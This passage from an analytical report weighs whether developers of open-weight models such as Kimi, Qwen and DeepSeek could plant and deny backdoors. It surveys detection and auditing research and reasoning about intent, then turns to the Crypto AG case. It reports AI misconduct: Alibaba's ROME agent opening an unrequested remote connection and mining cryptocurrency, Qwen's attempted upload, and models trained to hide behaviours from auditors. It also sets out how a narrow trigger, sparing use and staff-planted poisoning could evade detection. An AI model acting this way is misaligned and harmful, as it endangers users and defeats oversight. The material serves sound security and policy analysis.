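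Undisclosed use weakens the penalty for a backdoor, because customers who do not know they are using a developer's model cannot decide to drop it. The House committees warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A company using a product built on Kimi in this way might read about a backdoor in Kimi and assume it was unaffected.

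Anysphere, however, always knew it was using Kimi, and it has its own customers to protect. If someone proved that Kimi contained a backdoor, Anysphere would have a strong reason to replace it even if no Cursor user asked. The people who exposed Composer 2 would presumably look for other products built on the backdoored model. Concealment therefore protects a developer better in small, obscure products than in prominent ones. Some companies might also replace the model quietly to avoid admitting that they had used it, which would spare the developer some of the publicity.

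According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees propose an "AI bill of materials," a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers can trace what they are running. The list would also make the commercial penalty for a backdoor faster and more complete. Fedasiuk argues that disclosure rules work only if customers care enough to read the label and act on it, and expects cost-conscious startups to keep using Chinese models regardless. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, similarly expects companies and utilities to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost." Both are talking about a suspected risk, and a proven backdoor would be harder to ignore, especially for a company whose customers could sue it.

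### A conglomerate and a start-up

A hypothetical start-up worth $50 billion gets half of that value from foreign developers using its models. A hypothetical conglomerate is worth $300 billion, mostly because of its domestic business, and only 5 percent of its value comes from foreign use of its models. If proof of a backdoor wiped out all the value that comes from foreign use, the start-up would lose $25 billion and the conglomerate $15 billion.

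Suppose, as before, that a backdoor has a 0.3 chance of discovery, that investigators prove intent half the time, and that unproven suspicion costs a tenth as much as proof. The start-up's expected loss is then 0.3 × (0.5 × $25 billion + 0.5 × $2.5 billion), or about $4.1 billion, and the conglomerate's is about $2.5 billion. Either loss would deter a company from planting a backdoor for any ordinary commercial gain.

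The companies differ more in what happens to them afterwards. The start-up loses half its value and perhaps its ability to raise money, while the conglomerate loses one-twentieth of its value and stays in business. The conglomerate loses more than that if the scandal spreads to its other foreign businesses.

With a narrow payload, the chance of discovery might be 0.01 rather than 0.3. The expected losses would then fall to about $140 million for the start-up and $80 million for the conglomerate. Despite their multibillion-dollar valuations, a government could offer either company more than it would expect to lose.

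Moonshot looks more like the start-up and Alibaba more like the conglomerate. DeepSeek is harder to place because outsiders don't know how much of its income comes from abroad. But if Liang still controls DeepSeek, he would bear much of any fall in its value, and he is the person best placed to prevent a backdoor.

### Which losses would last

API customers could leave quickly. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of the Chinese models it uses almost immediately, although one that is embedded in a larger system would take up to six months. Customers who can switch this easily can also come back. Moonshot's recurring revenue more than tripled in two months, largely because of one good model, and a disgraced developer might hope for the same from its next release.

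After a proven backdoor, a developer probably could not win back trust just by releasing a better model. Customers can test whether a new model performs better, but they cannot confirm by testing that it has no backdoor. Companies with sensitive data could therefore distrust the developer through several releases, while hobbyists and cost-conscious startups might return within months.

Contracts with large cloud companies would be among the hardest losses to reverse, because Microsoft or Amazon would have to justify a renewed deal to its own customers and to Washington. A scandal would threaten the money from a stock market listing mainly before the shares are sold. In the months before Moonshot's offering, it could cost the company the $3 billion it hopes to raise. After the sale, Moonshot would keep the cash, and a fall in the share price would hurt whoever held the stock. Founders usually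 hold a lot of it, so the deterrent would weaken after the listing but not disappear.

How far a company fell behind its competitors would depend on whom customers blamed. In the most recent independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. If customers blamed only the guilty developer, most of them could move to another Chinese model of similar quality, and its rivals would gain everything it lost. If they blamed Chinese developers in general, the guilty company would lose the same foreign customers, but its Chinese rivals would lose theirs too, so it could compete with them better at home.

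## The chance of discovery, for broad and for narrow payloads

In the running example, a discovered backdoor costs the company $10 billion if investigators prove intent and $1 billion if they do not. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average cost is $5.5 billion. The expected loss exceeds a gain of $0.5 billion only if the chance of discovery is above about 9 percent. The 30 percent chance assumed in the example is much too low for some backdoors and much too high for others.

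### Copies that stay in circulation

A company that offers a model only through its own website can delete a backdoor overnight, and nobody outside has a copy to examine. A developer that publishes the weights loses that protection because it cannot recall the copies. Anyone who has one can test it for years, and the developer cannot know who is testing it or what they have tried.

Testers can also use methods that did not exist when the model came out. In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai presented a new detection method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and used it to look for censored political topics in Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, both from 2024 or earlier. For Qwen2.5, the method ranked those topics much higher on its list of suspicious prompts than would be expected by chance. The censorship was already known, but anyone who had hidden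 something in those weights in 2024 would have needed to defeat a test that did not exist yet.

If a backdoor has a 5 percent chance of being discovered each year, the chance of discovery within ten years is about 40 percent. Later discoveries hurt the company less because it has had the money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those ten years of risk are about as bad for the company as a 26 percent chance of immediate discovery, which is still well above 9 percent.

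The yearly chance probably wouldn't stay at 5 percent, though. It would rise as detection methods improve but fall as interest in the model fades, because researchers mostly test models that people are using, and few people will be running a 2026 model in 2036. Nobody has enough data to say which effect is larger.

### Why nobody can read the weights

Malware scanners can catch malicious code inserted into a model's files, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). A behavior learned in training is spread through the weights, so there is no line of code for a scanner to match.

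Backdoors are also hard to define. Hughes, Xing and colleagues observe in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that every model already contains a practically endless number of conditional rules. For example, a model answers in Spanish if a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before some text, and internally this may work much like a backdoor. Nothing inside the model distinguishes malicious rules from innocent ones. They conclude that defenders cannot find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do.

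That may be too strong, since some newer methods have found backdoors with little or no such knowledge. But it explains why the training data would be so useful. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had an AI monitor read samples of the training data for their own backdoored models. The monitor picked out planted examples even when they were a small share of the data. Outsiders can't do this with DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi because the developers keep the data private.

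### Scanning for triggers

Microsoft researchers built one of the more practical scanners, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to train the backdoor into them. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and collects its output under 510 different settings. Phrases that recur in the output may include the trigger, so the scanner places fragments of them in front of ordinary questions. It checks whether the model processes a fragment separately from the question, whether the answers become less varied, and whether they differ from the model's usual ones. Finally, it measures how much each of the ten most suspicious fragments changes the model's behavior.

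The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence, 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code, and none of the 13 clean models. But 13 models are too few to rule out a high false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5 percent of the time, and an accusation against Alibaba based on such a scanner would be hard to take seriously.

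The insecure-code models resemble the earlier example of the missing login check, but their trigger was a fixed phrase stating the year. The scanner counted such a model as caught if a fragment at least doubled its rate of vulnerable code, so this final check required the tester to have some idea of what the payload might be. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defense and warns that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

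A prompt can refer to a power utility by name, by abbreviation or by describing its business, so a trigger that targets the utility is defined by meaning rather than by a fixed phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind, already knowing the payload. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender knows the payload but not the trigger. Their simplest method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time and ranked them by how often each set off the payload. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves, which a real tester could not do. The three more elaborate methods never found the trigger. No existing method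 is guaranteed to detect a backdoor.

These experiments also show that triggers are often less precise than intended, which is a problem for saboteurs. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single piece of a five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor tied to Joe Biden also fired on mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97 percent of tests. A payload aimed at one utility might similarly affect neighboring utilities, so more people could notice it.

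Backdoors in the *ToxScreen* collection often changed the models' other behavior too. Many models became easier to talk into giving harmful answers, and some scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower than a clean version on a standard test of truthfulness. A tester needs the clean version to notice such a shift, but outsiders have no version they know to be clean when a developer trained the model from scratch.

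The same difficulty limits some impressive results from reading a model's weights without running it. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 percent accuracy in sorting poisoned adapters from harmless ones. An adapter is a small add-on file that modifies an existing model, so it isolates what somebody changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports recovering part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that later training had added to two small models. The method recovered none of 16 triggers when the attacker had adapted to it.

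Haselhorst and colleagues partly solved the problem of having no clean version to compare against. They train another public model, possibly from a different developer, to imitate the suspect model's internal computations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts. Where the two still differ sharply, the suspect model may be doing something that the ordinary prompts didn't trigger. In one test, the backdoor was triggered by gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The method scored 0.78 at ranking suspicious prompts, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order about 0.18. When the researchers acted as an attacker who knew about the method, they could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

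This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to check a finished model, because the method doesn't require knowing the trigger or the payload, though it does need a prompt close to the trigger. The test set had 518 groups of prompts, and the researchers deliberately asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That assumption is reasonable if the trigger is related to Harry Potter, but much less so if it is related to a regional power utility.

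### Bias, triggers and loyalties

How hard a planted behavior is to find also depends on its type. *AI Integrity* distinguishes broad ideological bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties. A model with a broad bias might favor Beijing's positions in every conversation. Because such a bias has no trigger, it is not a backdoor in the sense used here. Evaluators can find it by asking many politically sensitive questions. *AI Integrity* credits the US State Department's CCP-Narrative-Bench with doing so reliably, and also cites an evaluation of DeepSeek's models by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such tests are unlikely to reveal behavior that very few questions trigger.

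Most scanners look for basic backdoors. The US government also funded work on these through a research program called TrojAI. In the language-model tests described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), both the triggers and the responses were fixed sentences. A payload of slightly worse code would be harder to recognize.

A model with a secret loyalty advances somebody's interests across many situations and works out for itself how to do so. *AI Integrity* judged that current models were not yet capable of sophisticated secret loyalties but might be soon. Lamerton and Roger tested a limited one, in which Qwen2.5 models secretly favored a particular politician. Auditors who used fixed sets of prompts, without access to the weights, never detected the loyalty when they did not know which politician the models favored, even if they knew what circumstances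 activated it. When they knew the politician, the best technique succeeded 17 percent of the time.

Auditors of Chinese models start with a guess about whom the model might serve, nearly always the Chinese state. That guess should help them detect a loyalty that shows up in what the model advocates. It helps much less with a missing login check in code the model writes, because nothing in the code shows who will exploit it.

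Audits with more varied tools do better. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and an audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58 percent with the best additional tool. For the most resistant group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2 percent. Human auditors have also had mixed results. In a 2025 exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues summarize, three of four teams uncovered a hidden objective. In another exercise that year, auditors without access to a model's internals could not reliably tell which models were deliberately underperforming.

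In one *AuditBench* behavior, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The basic auditing agent rarely detected this. But when one tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. A narrowly targeted behavior can therefore still be discovered, at least when training has left traces of the target that the model can be made to repeat.

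*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a later method that did better still. Of 13 *AuditBench* models, seven passed a screening, and the method succeeded on all seven. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behavior in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to bring it out, so a model whose backdoor fired only occasionally would have been excluded.

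The *AuditBench* figures probably overstate what an audit of a real release would achieve. The agent knew there was something to find, whereas a real auditor who has found nothing after a week has to decide whether to continue. The planted behaviors also came from brief additional training, which Sheshadri and colleagues caution may make them easier to uncover than behaviors that arise more diffusely.

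### The arithmetic of narrowness

Suppose testers examine a model *n* times, and each test has the same independent probability *p* of exposing the backdoor. The chance that every test misses it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of discovery is

*d* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A single test exposes the backdoor only if the prompt contains the trigger, the payload appears, and the tester recognizes it as more than an ordinary mistake. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model omits the login check half the time when the trigger is present, and that a tester becomes suspicious of one omission in 50. If the trigger is any American customer, and one test prompt in ten mentions one, then *p* is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.001. If the trigger is one power utility, which appears in one test prompt in 10,000, *p* is 0.000001. The payload is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from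 the trigger.

After 5,000 tests the broad version has about a 99.3 percent chance of discovery and the narrow one about 0.5 percent. With an average loss of $5.5 billion on discovery, the results are:

| Chance of exposure per test | Chance of discovery in 5,000 tests | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.3% | $5.46 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39.3% | $2.16 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% | $0.27 billion |
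| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% | $0.03 billion |

Against a gain of $0.5 billion, the deterrent fails once the chance per test drops below about 1 in 52,000.

Running more tests of the same kind raises the chance of discovery only slowly. At a one-in-a-million chance per test, 20,000 tests bring the chance of discovery to about 2 percent. With *d* = 0.02, the expected loss in the original example falls from $1.65 billion to $0.11 billion, less than a quarter of what the company stands to gain. Reaching 9 percent would take about 95,000 tests, and reaching 50 percent would take about 700,000.

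Software can run 700,000 prompts without much difficulty. Writing prompts that mention the right customer is harder, and so is noticing one bad answer among hundreds of thousands.

### Repeated tests, investigations and smaller gains

Real tests are not independent, since many testers run the same published benchmarks. This mostly makes discovery less likely than the formula implies. If 5,000 tests are 50 different ones repeated 100 times, and each repetition gives the same result, the broad payload's chance of discovery drops from 99.3 percent to about 5 percent. If none of the 50 mentions the utility, repeating them will never expose the narrow payload.

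Testers can also choose prompts deliberately. Someone worried about utilities could go through a list of them, ask the model to write the same application for each, and compare the results with code written for an invented company. The comparison that found weaker code from Qwen3-Coder for a US defense contractor worked similarly. This kind of search could expose a trigger that random testing would almost never hit, if the tester picks the right industry.

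Ordinary use can also reveal suspicious behavior. Cohere came across Qwen's attempted upload without looking for a backdoor. Although the behavior was very rare, it became public about two months after the model's release. A missing login check would have been easier to overlook.

The best chance of exposing a narrow payload may come after somebody uses it. A utility that suffers a break-in has a strong reason to find out how the intruder got in. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of noticing the intrusion, a 30 percent chance of then tracing it to the missing check, and a 10 percent chance of going on to suspect the model and reproduce the behavior. The chance of discovery is then 0.6 percent per victim, and adding this to the 0.5 percent chance from testing roughly doubles the total. If the attacker uses the backdoor against 16 victims with the same odds, the chance of discovery passes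 9 percent, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to use it sparingly.

Published weights help such an investigation. If the utility's contractor kept a record of its prompts and the exact version of the model, investigators can run the same prompts through the same weights years later, and the developer cannot alter the evidence. Without those records, they may never trace the faulty code back to the model.

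A narrow payload may also be worth less to whoever plants it, in which case a smaller loss would be enough to deter them. In the example, narrowing the trigger from all American customers to one utility cuts the chance of discovery about 200-fold. This helps the attacker only if the gain shrinks by a smaller factor. With a 0.5 percent chance of discovery, the company would still need to gain more than about $27 million to make the backdoor worthwhile, and it is hard to see how Moonshot or Alibaba could earn that from one utility's customer records.

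However, the value of an attack doesn't have to fall in proportion to the number of targets. *AI Integrity* considers financially motivated criminals unlikely to attack models in this way, because ransomware and theft offer better returns. It considers governments the most likely attackers. An intelligence service might care more about one defense contractor than about a million ordinary businesses, and $27 million would be a modest price for lasting access to that contractor.

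## Passing off a planted behavior as an accident or someone else's work

If somebody finds the missing login check and traces it to the model, the developer will almost certainly deny planting it. It could say that training produced the behavior by accident, that an outsider poisoned the training data, or that the model picked the behavior up from another model's outputs. All three happen, so a denial would not sound absurd, but they do not explain every kind of behavior equally well.

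### Accidents in training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly elsewhere, is called emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it. In the original tests, training on the same insecure code did not cause it either when the user had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching.

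*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

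This would be a poor excuse for a backdoor, because these models misbehave on many topics and anyone testing them would soon notice. The follow-up by Dubiński and colleagues is more useful to an accused company. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned. Mixing insecure code into ordinary chat data had a similar effect, including in DeepSeek-V3.1. A developer that overlooked a small batch of bad examples could therefore release a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains a cue that nobody planted deliberately.

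It is unclear how often emergent misalignment occurs outside the laboratory. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is brittle and depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data. *Position* (2026) reports that models trained on harmless personal preferences gave misaligned answers about 5 percent of the time, while *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the usual datasets have no comparable effect.

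Accidental triggers do occur in commercial models, though. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports inappropriate responses to ordinary prompts in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. It also reports that Tülu 3, an open model from the American institute Ai2, sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85 percent of those uses came from a single coding dataset. Math problems formatted in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, made the model more likely to call a calculation tool it did not have. Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing was similar in one respect, because that model also tried to use tools the task did not require.

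Alibaba has published an even closer parallel in *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME. The report describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a conventional security problem, such as an intruder, but matched the firewall's timestamps to the training logs and found that the agent was responsible. It had opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, although no prompt had asked for either. This is Alibaba's own account, but the company published it ten months before the Qwen incident, when it had no upload to excuse.

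None of these accidents produced anything as precise as a login check that disappears for one customer. A general tendency to write weaker code for some groups of users, which researchers have reported in Qwen3-Coder, would be much easier to attribute to chance.

### Poisoning by an outsider

A company could also admit that somebody planted the behavior but blame an outsider for poisoning its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned data an attacker would have to add. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each contained some ordinary text, then the trigger,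 then gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. For the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, those documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

A spy would have no use for the payloads in this study. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, and in a second set of experiments taught a model to switch from English to German. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

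In a newer experiment, Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) built three small models on Qwen3's architecture, trained them on poisoned web text, and then post-trained them as agents using only clean data. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic," which could easily occur on Anthropic's own machines. The payload was a command to download and run whatever script the attacker had put at a fixed web address. The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts with such a path. It almost never did so without a trigger.

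So a trigger that names one company, combined with a payload an intruder would want, does not show that the developer was responsible. But this attack needed roughly half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1 percent of the training text, which is far more than 250. With a different trigger and only 2,500 documents, the command appeared on 1.4 percent of prompts. The payload was also a fixed piece of text that the model could memorize. Hu and colleagues did not show that poisoned web pages can teach a model to write subtle flaws suited to each program, as the login-check example would require.

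One such attack has already targeted DeepSeek. According to *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025, and it ended up in the training data for DeepSeek R1. Users could then exploit the text to get around the model's safety restrictions. If one person could do this, a claim that a foreign intelligence service had done something worse would not be ridiculous.

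A guilty company could make the same claim. Its staff could post poisoned documents on the public web under false names, let the company's software collect them, and feign surprise when investigators found them. The documents would be real, and investigators could not tell from the weights who had written them.

### Inheritance from another model

Developers often train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, called the teacher, in a process known as distillation. ROME's training data included roughly 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, of worked examples from teachers such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude. A company accused of planting a behavior could therefore say that it came from a teacher, perhaps an American one.

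Filtering a teacher model's outputs does not necessarily stop its traits from passing to a student model trained on them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a teacher a trait, such as a love of cats, have it do something unrelated, such as continuing sequences of numbers, and train a student on the results. When they then ask the student about animals, it also prefers cats. This effect, known as subliminal learning, can also transmit misalignment, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

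The effect is strongest when teacher and student began as the same model. The usual explanation is that, with the same starting weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs shifts its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much this match matters, using small models and a preference for a particular animal. They counted a transfer as successful if the student became more likely than any student in a comparison group to name the animal.

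When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97 percent of runs succeeded, with a typical increase among them of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19 percent succeeded and the typical increase was under 1 point, although one student gained 61 points. Transfer between unrelated models may also be easier when the training prompts cover many subjects, as they would in commercial distillation.

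Inheritance is therefore weakest as an excuse when a company would most want to use it. A Qwen model is most likely to inherit a hidden trait from an earlier Qwen model, which Alibaba also made. A startup that built its product on Qwen could blame inheritance much more convincingly.

The traits in these experiments were also general. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, which is roughly a constant push on the model's internal computations. Such a push seems unlikely to carry a rule about one power utility. A teacher could still pass on such a rule by writing flawed code for that utility in the examples the student copies, but the developer could then find those examples in the training data and show them to investigators.

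### Evidence of intent

The quickest check is whether the suspect model is the one the developer released. Anyone can compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the hash of the official download. If the hashes differ, somebody changed the file after release and the developer may be innocent. If they match, investigators can rule out later tampering with the weights, but not poisoned data or an accident in training.

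A precise trigger makes an accident less likely. Accidental triggers tend to be broad, like fishing or formal vocabulary, whereas a login check that disappears only for one utility looks deliberate. A broad trigger is weaker evidence of an accident, because deliberate backdoors can also fire more widely than intended, as the one tied to Joe Biden did. A precise trigger also doesn't show whether the developer or an outsider planted it, since both would want precision.

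A payload's usefulness to an attacker is also limited evidence that someone planted it. An intruder could gain a great deal from a missing login check, while nobody gains from a model that writes unrequested code after seeing the word "elucidate." But the cryptocurrency mining that Alibaba reported would have been useful to a thief too, and by Alibaba's account no thief was involved.

Investigators can also compare training stages, because some developers publish both the base model, as it was before post-training, and the finished assistant. A behavior that appears only in the assistant does not prove that the developer planted it, even though developers usually choose the post-training data themselves. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor rarely showed in the base model because that model had not yet learned to act as an agent. It emerged during post-training on clean data. Wang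 and colleagues compared a model's internal activity before and after a training stage and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona." Such a comparison can show what training changed in the model, but not whether anyone intended it.

Comparing a model with its competitors has the same limitation. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) proposes a statistical method for detecting when a model's answers on a topic differ systematically from those of other developers' models. One case is DeepSeek-R1 on subjects sensitive in China. Arbabi and Kerschbaum stress that the method measures relative differences and cannot determine whether anything in a model is intentional.

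Training records can reveal much more about where a behavior came from. Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that one optional personality, called "Nerdy," accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. Staff then checked the scores used in training and found that the one designed for this personality tended to favor answers mentioning goblins or gremlins. Outsiders could not have found this cause, even if they had noticed the pattern.

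Outsiders could investigate Tülu 3 because Ai2 had published its training data. Murray and colleagues wanted to know why the model denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They suspected about 250 examples that correct false claims, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. When they trained new versions with fewer of these examples, the false denials became less common. An accused company could offer a similar demonstration by identifying the data it blames and retraining without it. That would be good evidence of what caused the behavior, but not of who added the data.

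A company could also edit its records before showing them to anyone. *AI Integrity* recommends auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. Such records would be most convincing if an outside party had held a copy since before the model's release.

The strongest evidence that a behavior was planted would be testimony from an engineer who did the work, or an internal message ordering it. Such evidence is also the least likely to surface, and if it did, the company could still blame a rogue employee.

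### From suspicion to proof

Suppose investigators start with a 5 percent probability that the developer planted the behavior they are looking at. They then discover a very precise trigger, which they expect in 40 percent of cases where the developer is guilty and in 10 percent of the others. The evidence is therefore four times likelier under planting. Out of 1,000 such cases, the developer would be guilty in 50, and 20 of those would have a precise trigger. So would 95 of the 950 innocent cases. The probability of guilt is now

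20 / (20 + 95),

or about 17 percent. That is more than three times the starting figure, but innocence is still much more likely.

A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 46 percent, and a third to 77 percent, if all the pieces were independent. Often they would not be. For example, an outsider who poisoned the data would probably want both a precise trigger and a useful payload, so once investigators have found one, finding the other adds little evidence.

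The initial level of suspicion matters just as much. Someone who starts with a 30 percent suspicion of Alibaba would reach 63 percent on the same evidence that brings others to 17 percent. An official in Washington and a software company in Jakarta could therefore read the same investigation, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to keep using Qwen.

If *a*, the chance of proving intent after a discovery, is 0.1 instead of 0.5 in the running example, the expected loss is

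0.3 × (0.1 × $10 billion + 0.9 × $1 billion) = $0.57 billion,

down from $1.65 billion. This is still more than the $0.5 billion gain, but only just, and the deterrent fails if the chance of proof falls below about 7 percent. The chance of discovery needed to deter the company also rises, from about 9 percent to about 26 percent. Few narrow payloads are likely to face odds like that.

### Customers who do not wait for proof

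Customers can leave on suspicion alone, without the proof a court would require. A bank that thinks there is a 17 percent chance that Alibaba sabotaged its software has good reason to switch if a comparable model is available. *L0*, the cost of unproven suspicion in the formula, may therefore be much more than $1 billion. If it were $5 billion, the expected loss would return to $1.65 billion, even with a one-in-ten chance of proof.

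This is a strong reply, and it probably means the deterrent still works for behavior that looks bad enough. The Qwen incident is a reason not to rely on it too heavily, since most of the alarm passed once people had a plausible innocent explanation. A login check that disappeared only for an American utility would be harder to explain innocently, and the suspicion would presumably last longer.

Customers may also judge a company by whether it opens its records. How much a refusal should count against the company depends on how often innocent companies refuse. They may do so because the records could expose trade secrets, copyrighted books or unauthorized use of a competitor's model. If half of innocent companies and 90 percent of guilty ones would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 17 percent to only about 27 percent.

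If a trusted auditor could examine the records in private, innocent companies would have much less to fear. If only 10 percent of them still refused, compared with the same 90 percent of guilty companies, a refusal would raise the probability of guilt from 17 percent to about 65 percent, and few customers with sensitive data would stay.

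## What happened to technology companies after backdoor and spyware revelations

In the running example, proof that a company planted a backdoor costs it $10 billion, which would be a fifth of Moonshot's $50 billion valuation. No AI developer has yet had such a scandal, so any evidence for the figure has to come from other products. Since the 1990s, makers of cipher machines, music CDs, security software, laptops, servers and routers have faced revelations or accusations about something hidden in their products, and most of these companies kept most of their customers.

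### Crypto AG

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, for about $5.75 million. For decades, the company sold many of its customers machines with deliberately weakened encryption. The Washington Post reported this in 2020, using the agencies' internal histories. Sales more than tripled in the first five years, and customers in the early 1980s included Saudi Arabia, Iran, Italy and South Korea.

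Crypto's owners required that any weakness in its machines escape the usual statistical tests and, if found, be "easily masked as implementation or human errors." Such a cover story worked on Argentina, which concluded after the Falklands War of 1982 that its Crypto machines had exposed its messages. Crypto's mathematician flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

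In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto's best salesmen, and held him for nine months. The Post says Iran acted on old suspicions about the machines, but Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* reports that the CIA thought Iran wanted a bargaining chip for an Iranian under arrest in Switzerland. Bühler had known nothing about the real owners but came home suspicious, and in March 1994 he and a former engineer accused the company on Swiss television. The chief executive denied everything in the same program. In December the Swiss police found no grounds for further investigation. A Swiss military intelligence official had earlier told the CIA he could ensure that any official inquiry found no manipulation.

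At least six countries, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia, canceled or suspended their contracts, so customers sometimes leave without proof. But Iran resumed buying almost immediately, and many governments never replaced their machines. Leaving did not always help either. Egypt at one point turned to Mils Electronic, an Austrian supplier that Western intelligence also controlled.

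By the mid-1990s, Crypto survived only on American government money. The scandal was probably not the main cause. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the company had already stopped making a profit in 1987, when there was a recession and governments were beginning to develop their own encryption.

Proof arrived in February 2020, after the CIA had gotten out. New owners had bought Crypto's remaining assets in 2018 for an estimated $50 million to $70 million. One of them, the Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde, took over the foreign business and the brand name, apparently without knowing who was selling. He had trusted the machines because he assumed that Crypto's government customers had tested them and would have left if something were wrong. Switzerland suspended the export license of his new company, Crypto International, and by July the company planned to lay off 83 of its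 85 employees. The loss was nearly total, but it fell on someone who had not rigged anything, and the Swiss government acted before anyone could see what customers would do.

### Supermicro

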